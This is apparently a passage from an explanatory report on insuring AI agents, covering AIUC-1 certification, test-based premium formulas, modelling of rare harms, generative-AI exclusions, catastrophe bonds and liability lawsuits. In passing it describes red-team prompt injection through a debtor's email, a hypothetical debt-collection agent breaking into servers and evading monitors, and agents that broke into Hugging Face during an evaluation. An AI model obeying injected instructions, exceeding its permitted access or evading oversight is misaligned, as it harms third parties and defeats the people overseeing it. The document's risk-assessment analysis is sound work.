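| Benchmark | How the agent compares with others on standard tasks | Give several companies' agents the same instructions |
| Performance evaluation | How often the agent fails in ordinary use | Run thousands of invented debts and count the mistakes |
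| Red teaming | How badly the agent fails under attack | Hide an instruction in a debtor's email to release other people's records |
| Chaos testing | Whether one fault spreads through a larger system | Corrupt one agent's output and see whether other agents act on it |

To check whether an AI agent would break into a company's server, testers could tell it to recover a debt and put a poorly protected copy of the server within its reach.

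AIUC runs the technical tests itself, while outside auditors check the safeguards and paperwork of the company seeking certification. According to Sensiba, an auditing firm that does this work, the company fixes the weaknesses that testers find and then goes through a final audit, after which AIUC issues the certificate. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make companies take particular steps to get certified.

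The voice-AI company ElevenLabs says it was the first company to put an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1 into effect. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and one of its customers got its own agent certified in four weeks. ElevenLabs' announcement does not give the policy's limit, its price, or the number of tests the agents failed.

Even a perfect score would leave considerable uncertainty. If an agent passed all 5,835 tests and they resembled its ordinary work, an insurer could be 95 percent confident only that it would fail less than about once in 1,950 cases. An agent handling 500,000 cases a year could still fail more than 250 times. Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand than ordinary work, so the true failure rate may be much lower, but the test score doesn't show by how much.

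Once the insurer is satisfied, it sets the limit, the premium and the conditions. It might cover the startup for up to $10 million on condition that a person approves every payment. Trout and colleagues point out that a lapsed certificate can also give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim.

### When the agent changes

AIUC-1 requires outside testers to repeat several of the tests at least every three months, including those for harmful outputs and unauthorized actions. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter because attack methods change quickly. Trout and colleagues expect ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, to change about every five years. ISO 42001 requires reliability testing but, unlike AIUC-1, sets no minimum score. Trout and colleagues' report discloses a conflict of interest, since three of its authors work for AIUC.

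Suppose the larger company replaces the model a week after a quarterly test. The startup has to decide in advance which changes need formal approval, and run its own tests before making them. But unless the policy requires an outside test after such a change, the new version could handle more than 100,000 cases before the next quarterly test. AIUC recommends that banks reassess an agent after a change to its model, instructions, tools or permissions. An insurer could require the same in its policies.

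### What other insurers test

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, notes that the reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Its product backs a seller's promise about how well a model will work. Armilla, a Canadian company whose policies are backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model before covering it and pays for losses if the model's performance later deteriorates. The startup Testudo focuses on lawsuits against businesses that use generative AI and keeps data on past suits to help judge that risk.

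Insurers using these approaches can reach different conclusions about the same agent. A performance test could miss the break-in, because an agent that hacks into servers may still be very good at collecting debts. A database of lawsuits would show what similar claims had cost, but not whether this agent was likely to cause one. The coverage limits are similar to those of other new AI policies. Munich Re's $50 million is also the highest figure Trout and colleagues give for policies written specifically for AI.

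### Setting a price without past claims

Insurers usually estimate future claims from past ones. AI agents have a short history, and last year's claims may say little about this year's agents. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks agents can complete by themselves is doubling about every four months. They propose using test results in place of some of the missing claims data:

Premium = (S × P × E × C × I × A) / (1 − m)

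S is the average cost of an incident, P is the chance of an incident each time the agent is used, and E is how much the company uses it. C adjusts for the system's design and safeguards, I for the industry, and A for failures that could hit many customers at once. The insurer's profit margin is m.

Insurers can use performance evaluations to estimate the probability of an incident (P). They can estimate its cost from similar accidents that didn't involve AI, since a leaked account record costs much the same whether an employee or an agent leaks it. Red teaming helps show how bad the worst incidents could be. For exposure (E), Trout and colleagues prefer to measure how much a company uses AI rather than its revenue, because a large company may barely use its agent.

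In the following example, the startup considers a fix that makes the agent check every account before sending a demand. The design adjustment stays at 1 because the tests already measure the fix's effect. The insurer adds 25 percent because debt collection produces costlier disputes than most other work, another 20 percent for failures that affect many customers at once, and a profit margin of 25 percent.

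| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cases a year | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Rate of costly mistakes in tests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Costly mistakes expected a year | 50 | 20 |
| Average claim | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Expected claims | $400,000 | $160,000 |
| With the industry adjustment | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| With the adjustment for shared failures | $600,000 | $240,000 |
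| Premium | $800,000 | $320,000 |

The fix saves $480,000 a year in premiums. If it costs $240,000 a year, the startup will make it.

But an insurer may not trust its tests enough to cut the premium by 60 percent. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security, and nuclear insurers up to about 40 percent for good engineering reports. A 25 percent discount would save the startup $200,000, which would not cover the cost of the fix, even though the fix lowers expected claims by $300,000 after the industry adjustment. A 40 percent discount would save $320,000, which would cover it.

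### Harms too rare to count

This calculation works for mistakes that turn up in tests. A damaging break-in might happen once in millions of cases, so testers may well never see one. The insurer could instead build a causal model, dividing the break-in into steps and estimating the probability of each separately.

Suppose the agent tries to enter an outsider's computer once in every 100,000 cases, or five times a year. Suppose also that safeguards stop 98 percent of the attempts, and that a fifth of the successful ones cause a $20 million loss. The insurer should then expect such a loss once every 50 years on average, which works out to $400,000 a year. If the safeguards stop only 90 percent of attempts, the average annual cost rises to $2 million. Testing the safeguards can therefore greatly change the estimate, even if no tester sees a complete break-in.

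However, the steps may not be independent. An agent skilled enough to get into a server may also be better at avoiding the monitor. The American government used a similar model to estimate nuclear accidents, and the estimate proved too optimistic.

Insurers can also ask experts to estimate the risk. Suppose three experts put the annual chance of a $10 million claim at 0.5, 2 and 5 percent. The average implies $250,000 of expected claims, but a cautious insurer might charge for the highest estimate, $500,000. Weil argues that such surcharges are useful because a developer can reduce them by making its system easier to evaluate. If the startup gave the testers more access and they persuaded the insurer to use the average, it could save $250,000 without improving the agent. Surcharges could also discourage developers from avoiding tests that might reveal defects, as long as the insurer charges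 more for missing evidence than for evidence of defects.

### Writing disasters in advance

An expert can estimate the chance of an accident only after someone has thought of it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a systematic way to imagine possible accidents. It divides disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. People tend to assume that the worst event they remember is the worst that can happen, so insurers who look only at past losses will miss much of the risk.

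The exercise is modeled on an American program for terrorism insurance. In one round, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the size of the bomb, the amount of cesium, the wind and the time of day. Nothing like it had happened before, but the detail let insurers work out which of their customers would be affected.

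Carpenter and colleagues would repeat a similar exercise for AI:

1. An organization writes a detailed account of how an AI system could cause a disaster.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often this might happen and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates as real incidents occur.
4. The organization combines the estimates for imagined and real events.
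5. It publishes the scenario and the new figures.
6. It writes another scenario, and the process starts again.

The writers and the underwriters should work separately because someone who has just invented a vivid disaster may exaggerate how likely it is. The writers should also describe what people could have done at each stage to prevent the disaster. Developers could use these descriptions to design new tests. For example, if the debt-collection agent enters a freight company's server in a story, the writer would have to explain how it got the password and why nobody stopped it.

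Underwriters estimate annual risk by multiplying the frequency of a loss by its average size. A disaster expected once in 100 years at a cost of $5 billion adds $50 million a year to the estimate. If an analyst who doesn't take part in the exercise notices 30 percent of these dangers, the other 70 percent, or $35 million a year, goes uncounted.

Carpenter and colleagues measure this error against the underwriters' own estimates, so the mathematics can't show that those estimates are right. The researchers acknowledge that underwriters never see the true cost of an imagined disaster. In the researchers' model, random mistakes leave the average estimate correct but make it less precise. If most underwriters share a mistaken belief about AI, repeating the exercise could make them more confident without making them more accurate.

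Detail makes a scenario useful but also makes its probability hard to interpret. A radioactive bomb on one particular corner in Atlanta is far less likely than one somewhere in the United States. An insurer has to estimate the probability of the larger group of events that the scenario represents, without counting the same event under two scenarios.

### Sharing what insurers learn

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers should build much of this system together, because rivals could copy whatever any one insurer paid for. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool data on incidents and near misses, agree on definitions, support common standards and study failures that could affect many customers at once. The paper's authors come from insurers, universities and AI companies, and not all of them endorse every proposal.

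Trout and colleagues also propose replacing some audits with data from the companies that supply AI models. A supplier could report which version of the model the startup uses, how often safeguards block its requests and how often the agent takes risky actions. The insurer would then learn about a model update within days instead of waiting for the next test. The startup might worry about how much this reveals about its business, so they suggest sharing some of the data only as anonymous totals.

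After a major loss, an insurer could require a structured report on the cause before settling the claim. This would discourage companies from avoiding written findings that might help someone sue, as they often do after cyberattacks. It would also give the insurer better evidence for pricing future coverage.

### The model's developer may escape the test

The AIUC-1 standard applies to finished AI agents and sets no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying models. A startup that builds an agent has to check how its supplier handles data, security and legal compliance, but the standard does not require anyone to inspect how the supplier trains or contains its models. For catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, the startup must "implement or document" safeguards, so describing the supplier's safeguards might be enough.

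AIUC has good reason to test the finished agent, because the same model can be safe when it summarizes documents and dangerous when it controls a bank account. Testing the model alone would miss much of the risk. But a test of the debt-collection agent doesn't cover what happens inside the model developer's laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so certifying OpenAI's customers would not have prevented the break-in.

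Insurance for the startup could still put some pressure on its supplier. If a rival's safer model lowered the premium by $80,000, the startup would have a reason to switch. That pressure weakens when the insurer excludes losses caused by the underlying model, because the insurer then saves little when its customers choose a safer one. Trout and colleagues recommend this exclusion for now because one defect could affect thousands of policies.

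Insurers would have to cover model developers to influence them directly. Weil proposes requiring this coverage, with annual company-wide policies and premiums based on evaluations, the computing power used in training and how widely the company releases its models. A major new training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would lead the insurer to reconsider the policy, so the price of insurance could affect development as well as release.

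The methods for judging these companies are less advanced. Trout, Dattani and Kvist acknowledged in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers still lacked sophisticated models of the risks from the most advanced systems. Weil accepts that the most extreme risks would barely affect premiums. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, a one-in-10,000 annual chance of a catastrophe adds $100,000 to expected annual claims, whether the catastrophe costs $1 billion or $16 trillion.

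### Who should the testers answer to?

Several American proposals would have government-licensed private organizations certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such organizations. Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own certifiers, who would have a financial reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies similarly paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their securities, and could choose whichever agency gave the best rating.

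Weil would make the testers accountable to an insurer. An insurer has to pay if it approves a dangerous system and someone is hurt, so it benefits from an accurate test. In 1894, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because they were paying for fires caused by faulty electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy appliances are usually the people a faulty one would hurt. An AI agent, by contrast, may hurt strangers who never chose to use it.

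The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. A debt-collection startup, for example, could submit an agent that only writes letters and leave out the one that searches for debtors' assets. Zeltser adds that a company can meet some of the requirements on safety and social harm with documents alone.

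AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if the agents it certified caused losses. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays, since other insurers also provide the cover. A company that earns fees for every certificate but pays only a small part of the claims has reason to certify as many agents as it can.

Even an insurer that pays every claim may accept a superficial test. A policy with a 1 percent chance of a large claim each year has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one. For most of that time, a careless insurer could look more profitable than a careful one and win over its customers by requiring less testing. The paperwork from a superficial test can also help customers win in court, even if the test prevents no harm.

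Weil recognizes that an insurer can bear the loss and still judge risk poorly. He would require insurers to hold enough capital, leave part of each loss with the developer, disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones. Publishing the test results would let outsiders check whether agents that did well later caused fewer losses.

### Do the tests prevent incidents?

Trout and colleagues argue that such tests work, mainly using evidence from other kinds of insurance. Neither their evidence nor ElevenLabs' account compares incidents at companies that have AIUC-1 certificates with incidents at similar companies that don't.

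In their figures for cyber insurance, the gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers, measured by the share of premiums spent on claims, grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks were surging. They think better underwriting and safety advice explain part of the gap. But sorting insurers by that share would produce a gap even if they differed only in luck. An insurer can also spend less on claims by choosing safer customers, without making any of them safer.

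In a German survey, losses from cyberattacks rose over four years by about 70 percent at insured businesses and by 250 percent across the economy. The insured businesses may have been more careful to begin with, so the difference may not be entirely due to insurance.

Medicine offers the most encouraging precedent. Starting in the 1980s, American anesthesiologists studied insurers' records of malpractice claims to identify specific mistakes they could correct, and doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices got premium discounts of 15 to 25 percent. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though equipment and drugs also improved.

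AIUC estimates that reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The figures also cover the whole industry, most of which had no AIUC-1 certificate, so they can't isolate the effect of the tests. AIUC could learn more by introducing a new requirement at different times for different customers and comparing their incidents per million tasks, much as Boomhower did with the Texas drillers.

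## What happens when insurers refuse to cover AI

An insurer that can't tell a careful AI company from a careless one can refuse to cover both. Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which until now have mostly covered it by accident. If a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, the insurer may have to pay for an AI system's mistake as it would for an employee's. This is called silent AI cover, and it accounts for more than 90 percent of insured AI risk, according to figures from the broker Aon in the Hindustan Times. Few insurers charge for it. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model or price AI risks, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

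Suppose the debt-collection agent writes to a debtor's employer and falsely accuses the debtor of fraud. The debtor sues the debt-collection firm for defamation. The firm's general liability policy probably covers the claim, because such policies usually cover defamation and this one doesn't mention AI.

Insurers can avoid such claims by using optional exclusions for generative AI from Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers. The exclusions took effect in January 2026, and Carrier Management (2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover for only that last category, and the third removes cover for injury and damage caused by a company's products and finished work. If its policy included the broadest exclusion,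 the debt-collection firm would have to pay the defamed debtor itself. The exclusion would matter less to the freight company, because a general liability policy was unlikely to cover its deleted records anyway.

### An exclusion on file may not be in any policy

American insurers generally file new policy wording with state regulators before using it, so the filings show what insurers might exclude. The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025 (Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Of these, 2,369 were in force, meaning the insurer could use the wording in that state. A single insurer can account for dozens of records by filing the same form across the country. More than 60 insurance groups had filed exclusions, but not all had started using them (Phillips,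 2026, *Viewpoint*).

Regulators have rarely rejected AI exclusions. Of those filed in the first few months of 2026, they had approved more than 41 percent and rejected less than 1 percent, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* by the Big "I", an insurance agents' association. The Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an underwriter can add to one customer's policy and leave out of another's. AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

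There is no public count of the policies that contain these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Carrier Management in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In November, Bloomberg Law still described their rollout as limited.

Customers may resist AI exclusions. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer did so, the Hindustan Times reported. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's brokerage, thinks it will become impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). For example, if a manager makes a bad decision after reading an AI summary, the insurer and the customer could argue for years about whether the manager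 or the AI caused the loss.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion that would avoid this argument by excluding claims over any "actual or alleged" use of AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, objects that a defendant could then lose its cover merely because the plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI. Victims usually want the defendant to be insured, so they might leave AI out of their complaints, and courts would learn less about what the system did.

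Some insurers that cover cyberattacks are adding AI cover or making it explicit. Airmic, a British association of risk managers, sees no clear evidence that cyber insurers want to exclude AI, and says most policies treat an AI-enabled attack like any other. The insurer CFC wrote AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. But the National Law Review reports that insurers are adding exclusions for narrower AI risks, such as biased algorithms, to many cyber policies.

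Insurance against AI-enabled attacks covers a company that an AI agent attacks, but it may not cover the company whose agent carried out the attack. CSIS reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised them to check how their insurance policies define "user". If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover an agent's actions.

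### One flaw and 10,000 claims

Insurers are most afraid of a single flaw that causes losses at thousands of companies at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim this year. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 of them and will almost never get more than 130, so $130 million is enough for nearly any year. Now suppose all the customers use the same AI model, and there is a 1 percent chance that a flaw in it harms them all. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion to pay all the claims if that happens. If investors want 8 percent a year for the capital they put at risk, the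 insurer has to charge each customer about $10,000 when the claims are unrelated and $89,000 when the customers share a model, before its other costs.

Insurers usually pass some of their largest risks to reinsurers, which pool them with risks from other insurers. Pooling works less well for AI because the other insurers' customers may use the same model, so one flaw could lead to claims at several insurers at once. However, a flaw might harm only some of those customers, since companies use AI in different ways and some would catch the error.

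It is unclear how likely such an event is. Marsh's chief executive says AI has led to very few claims so far. A July 2026 report from AIUC, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Some in the industry call such warnings overblown and see them as a campaign to sell new insurance products.

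An exclusion based on this fear does little to reward care. The debt-collection firm can supervise its agent closely, but another company trained the model, and only that company can fix a flaw in it. An insurer worried about such a flaw would turn away careful and careless firms alike.

### How lost cover might make an agent safer

Excluding AI from customers' policies could still put pressure on the developer. Suppose 1,000 firms use the debt-collection agent, and its mistakes cost each firm an average of $100,000 a year. As long as insurers pay for these losses and charge every firm the same premium, the firms have little reason to care about the mistakes. Once insurers exclude AI, each firm has to pay for its own losses.

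A test that prevents 80 percent of these losses is then worth $80,000 a year to each firm, or $80 million to all of them combined. The firms could stop buying the agent, pay less for it, or demand an indemnity, which is a promise that the developer will cover their losses. If the test costs $50 million, the developer now has a reason to run it.

But the firms have to know they have lost their cover. If half of them don't notice, the test is worth only $40 million to the others, and the developer skips it. Building contractors could easily miss the change. In a survey of more than 1,000 people in the industry, 38 percent said AI was having a measurable effect on their business. Rosanes writes that under the broadest exclusion, a contractor who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project. Large construction companies employ people to watch for such changes, while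 small ones rely on their brokers. Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from state-regulated insurers that would replace the lost cover.

A firm that does notice may decide to stay uninsured, and if it is judgment-proof, losing its insurance gives it little extra reason to be careful. The people it harms can then no longer collect from an insurer. They may sue the developer instead, which would raise the developer's expected liability, but they would first have to find out that the developer was partly at fault.

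Other firms will ask developers for an indemnity and fail to get it. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A firm that pays $50,000 a year and loses $5 million could recover only 1 percent of its loss. According to CSIS, other developers offer similar terms, and even large companies accept them because they have so few leading models to choose from. However, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google accept some of their business customers' risk by protecting them against intellectual property claims.

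A rich developer could offer broader indemnities and pay the claims from its own funds. It would then have a reason to prevent the losses, but no insurer would check whether it was doing so. A developer that underestimated the risk might promise to pay and still skip testing.

### Will refusal lead to standards, or just to less AI?

Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, expects the exclusions to do some good. Researchers have long asked for outside testing and risk assessments, with little success. If companies can't insure AI without such checks, the industry has a clear incentive to develop safety standards. In the 2010s, nervous cyber insurers helped make it normal for employees to give a second proof of identity when logging in. Riedenstein accepts that companies might adopt AI more slowly while the standards are being developed.

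CSIS thinks the exclusions will slow adoption without making AI much safer. It argues that, for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. It contrasts the United States with China, where four government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 to expand insurance for AI and other new technologies. CSIS recommends a scheme of licensed private AI testers. The nonprofit Fathom developed that scheme and paid for the CSIS research.

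The history of cyber insurance fits the CSIS view better. Cyber insurers spread two-factor authentication by selling policies to companies that adopted it. A blanket AI exclusion applies to tested and untested agents alike, so a company can't gain cover by testing its agents. Refusal can lead to standards only if some insurers keep selling cover to companies that meet them. AIUC and a few other specialist insurers do this, but their coverage limits are low.

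Many companies want this cover. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 people who help choose their companies' insurance. More than 90 percent saw a need for generative AI cover, and two thirds said they would pay higher premiums for it. Their answers did not commit them to buying it, however, and the premium for a correlated risk could be many times what they had in mind.

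Slower adoption could prevent some harm because fewer agents would be in use. But an exclusion discourages low-risk uses, such as drafting letters, as much as it discourages using agents that can break into servers. Insurers have barely begun to use the exclusions, so their effect on adoption is still a prediction. Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They noted that insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and expect a separate AI insurance market to develop as the cyber insurance market did.

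### Developers with little insurance

The leading developers already have far less insurance than they might need. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI had roughly $300 million of AI cover and considered supplementing it by setting aside some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

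Anthropic doubts that insurers could cover a catastrophe. It also warned in its October 2026 stock-market filing that it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all, and could face "potentially significant uninsured losses", according to the National Law Review. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks these losses are.

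A developer that can pay for all the harm it causes may be more careful without insurance, because full cover at a fixed premium removes its reason to run the four-week test. But $300 million of cover would lower the value of the test only from $240 million to about $238 million, so the developer would still run it. A developer without insurance also has no insurer demanding its test results, which matters most if its managers are overconfident.

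### Catastrophe bonds and government backstops

Investors might cover catastrophes that insurers won't. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them interest. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the money pays for the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back. An independent Catastrophic Risk Index would rate each developer's safety, and developers with worse ratings would pay more interest.

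The proposal estimates the interest at 10 to 14 percent a year. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, together they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. If one developer had a $100 million bond, and running the four-week test improved its rating enough to lower the interest from 14 to 10 percent, it would save $4 million a year, far less than the test costs. With a $1 billion bond it would save $40 million a year, still too little to cover the test. The discount could pay for cheaper precautions, though, and a bad public rating might also worry customers.

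The incentives a bond creates also depend on what triggers payment. A court judgment would identify the responsible company accurately but could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be faster but might not match the harm. The bonds could also pay out when AI losses across the industry pass a certain level. This avoids disputes about blame, but AI Frontiers acknowledges that it could make each developer less careful by spreading the cost of one company's failure.

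Some industry officials want the US government to provide a backstop, which would pay for losses above a certain amount. Congress created one for terrorism insurance in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. According to CSIS, AIUC's July report warned that the terrorism scheme works as a subsidy and cited evidence that it has caused moral hazard. CSIS prefers a design like the Price-Anderson Act's for nuclear power. In the version AIUC's report sketches, private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million and an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions before the government paid anything.

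A free backstop could leave a rich developer with as little reason to be careful as one that couldn't pay for the harm it caused. The table applies these arrangements to the testing example, in which an accident causes $30 billion of harm.

| How the developer would pay for the accident | What the test saves the developer | Does it run the $205 million test? |
|---|---:|---|
| At least $30 billion of its own | $240 million | Yes |
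| $10 billion of its own | $80 million | No |
| $10 billion of its own and a $100 million bond, with lower interest after the test | $84 million | No |
| At least $30 billion of its own, but the government pays everything above $10 billion for free | $80 million | No |
| The same backstop, for a fee equal to the government's expected cost | $240 million | Yes |

The fee in the last row would be $200 million without the test and $40 million with it. To set the fee, the government would have to judge how safe the developer's system was, the same problem that led insurers to refuse cover.

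### Could a safety report cost executives their insurance?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could help enforce a voluntary agreement among AI companies on safety controls. According to the Hindustan Times, he said in a social media post that if a safety problem was reported internally under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances use it to deny directors-and-officers cover. Executives might then have to pay for their own defense and any damages.

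Suppose an engineer reports that the debt-collection agent has been breaking into outside computers. The executives release it anyway, it wipes the freight company's records, and shareholders sue the executives for ignoring the warning. If the executives had expected to lose their insurance cover, they would have had a strong personal reason to fix the agent after reading the report, but also a reason to prevent anyone from writing it. They could have told engineers to raise concerns by phone, or defined reportable problems so narrowly that few counted.

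Insurers can encourage honesty by penalizing false answers. According to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), underwriters now ask AI companies for evaluation results, and an insurer may later use those statements to deny a claim. A company could therefore lose its cover for hiding a failed test, when disclosing it might only have raised its premium. The company would still have some reason to run fewer tests, unless the insurer requires them.

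Sacks's idea would probably encourage silence if executives could lose their cover merely because a report existed. It would work better if they lost cover only for hiding a report or failing to act on it. American aviation goes further in protecting people who report problems. Pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands of reports a year to a confidential system that removes their names and gives them limited protection from penalties. CSIS recommends a similar system for AI incidents.

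## What AI companies have changed after lawsuits and insurer warnings

Since families began suing AI companies over chatbots in 2024, the companies have set age limits, added parental controls and postponed some releases. Regulators and reporters were pressing the same companies at the same time, so the lawsuits may not be the only reason for these changes.

### What would count as evidence

Timing is the easiest evidence to check, but it usually can't show whether a lawsuit caused a company to change its testing. A company that adds a test for a harm soon after someone sues over it may be responding to the suit, or to the news stories and official inquiries that also follow a death. Timing also can't show liability's effect on companies that test carefully for fear of lawsuits, because they may never be sued.

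Companies' stated reasons for changing a product deserve some skepticism, since few lawyers would let a client announce that it made the change because it expected to lose in court. Internal documents would be better evidence, especially a memo in which managers weighed expected damages against the cost of a test, but few of these become public when a case settles.

Comparing a sued company with rivals that were not sued can help show whether the lawsuit led it to change its product. If only the sued company makes the change, the lawsuit probably mattered. If its rivals make the same change in the same month, the cause may be a regulator or bad publicity, though the lawsuit may also have influenced the rivals by raising the damages they expect to pay.

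The evidence that liability or insurance caused a change is strong if the timing fits and a stated reason, a document or a comparison with rivals supports it, but weak if the timing fits and something else explains the change equally well. A company can add a safeguard without testing anything, so evidence about safeguards isn't always evidence about testing.

### Driverless cars

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Two days later, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. It changed the software that had made the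 car pull over, and its cars returned to the streets in 2024 with people behind the wheel.

Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, about a thousandth of the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand. The withdrawal of Cruise's cars shows that a regulator can take a product off the road within days, but it is not evidence that damages can do the same.

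Tesla lost a much larger case in August 2025, when a federal jury in Miami ordered it to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, reached for a dropped phone, and the car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman standing beside it and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla, and $200 million of the award was punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, so it apparently expected to lose much less.

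The award was still less than two weeks of Tesla's 2024 profit. When the jury decided the case, Tesla had just begun carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin, with an employee in each car to watch the driving. In January 2026 it removed the employee from some of the cars. The robotaxis don't run the same software as the 2019 car, and Tesla may have had good safety data, but these events don't suggest that the verdict slowed the company down. Federal investigators had a more visible effect. In December 2023, after they looked into Autopilot crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars to improve the system's checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

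### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to one of these chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She alleged that Character.AI neither alerted her nor offered help when her son expressed suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Her case was mainly about the product's design and lack of warnings, not a particular test the company had skipped.

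On the day Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports. Such safeguards take more than a day to build, so the company may have known that the suit was coming, or it may have planned the changes anyway and hurried the announcement.

The judge later let most of Garcia's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot wrote, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Other families sued too. On October 29, 2025, a year after Garcia's suit, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then. About a tenth of its 20 million users were minors, according to SiliconANGLE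 (2025).

The company gave other reasons, saying that news reports and regulators had raised questions about what teenagers might encounter and that it had listened to parents and safety experts. The chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, presented the decision as the right thing to do. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes the pressure that had built up by then. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was questioning seven companies about how their chatbots affect children. Reporters had found characters on the platform based on dead teenagers, and one based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter who claimed to be a child. Two senators announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before Character.AI announced its limit.

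Meta announced that parents would be able to block their children from chatting with its AI characters after Reuters published internal guidelines that had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Bad publicity therefore seems able to prompt a similar, if milder, change. But the comparison is imperfect because Meta was also facing thousands of lawsuits over its social media apps, so it already had reason to worry about juries.

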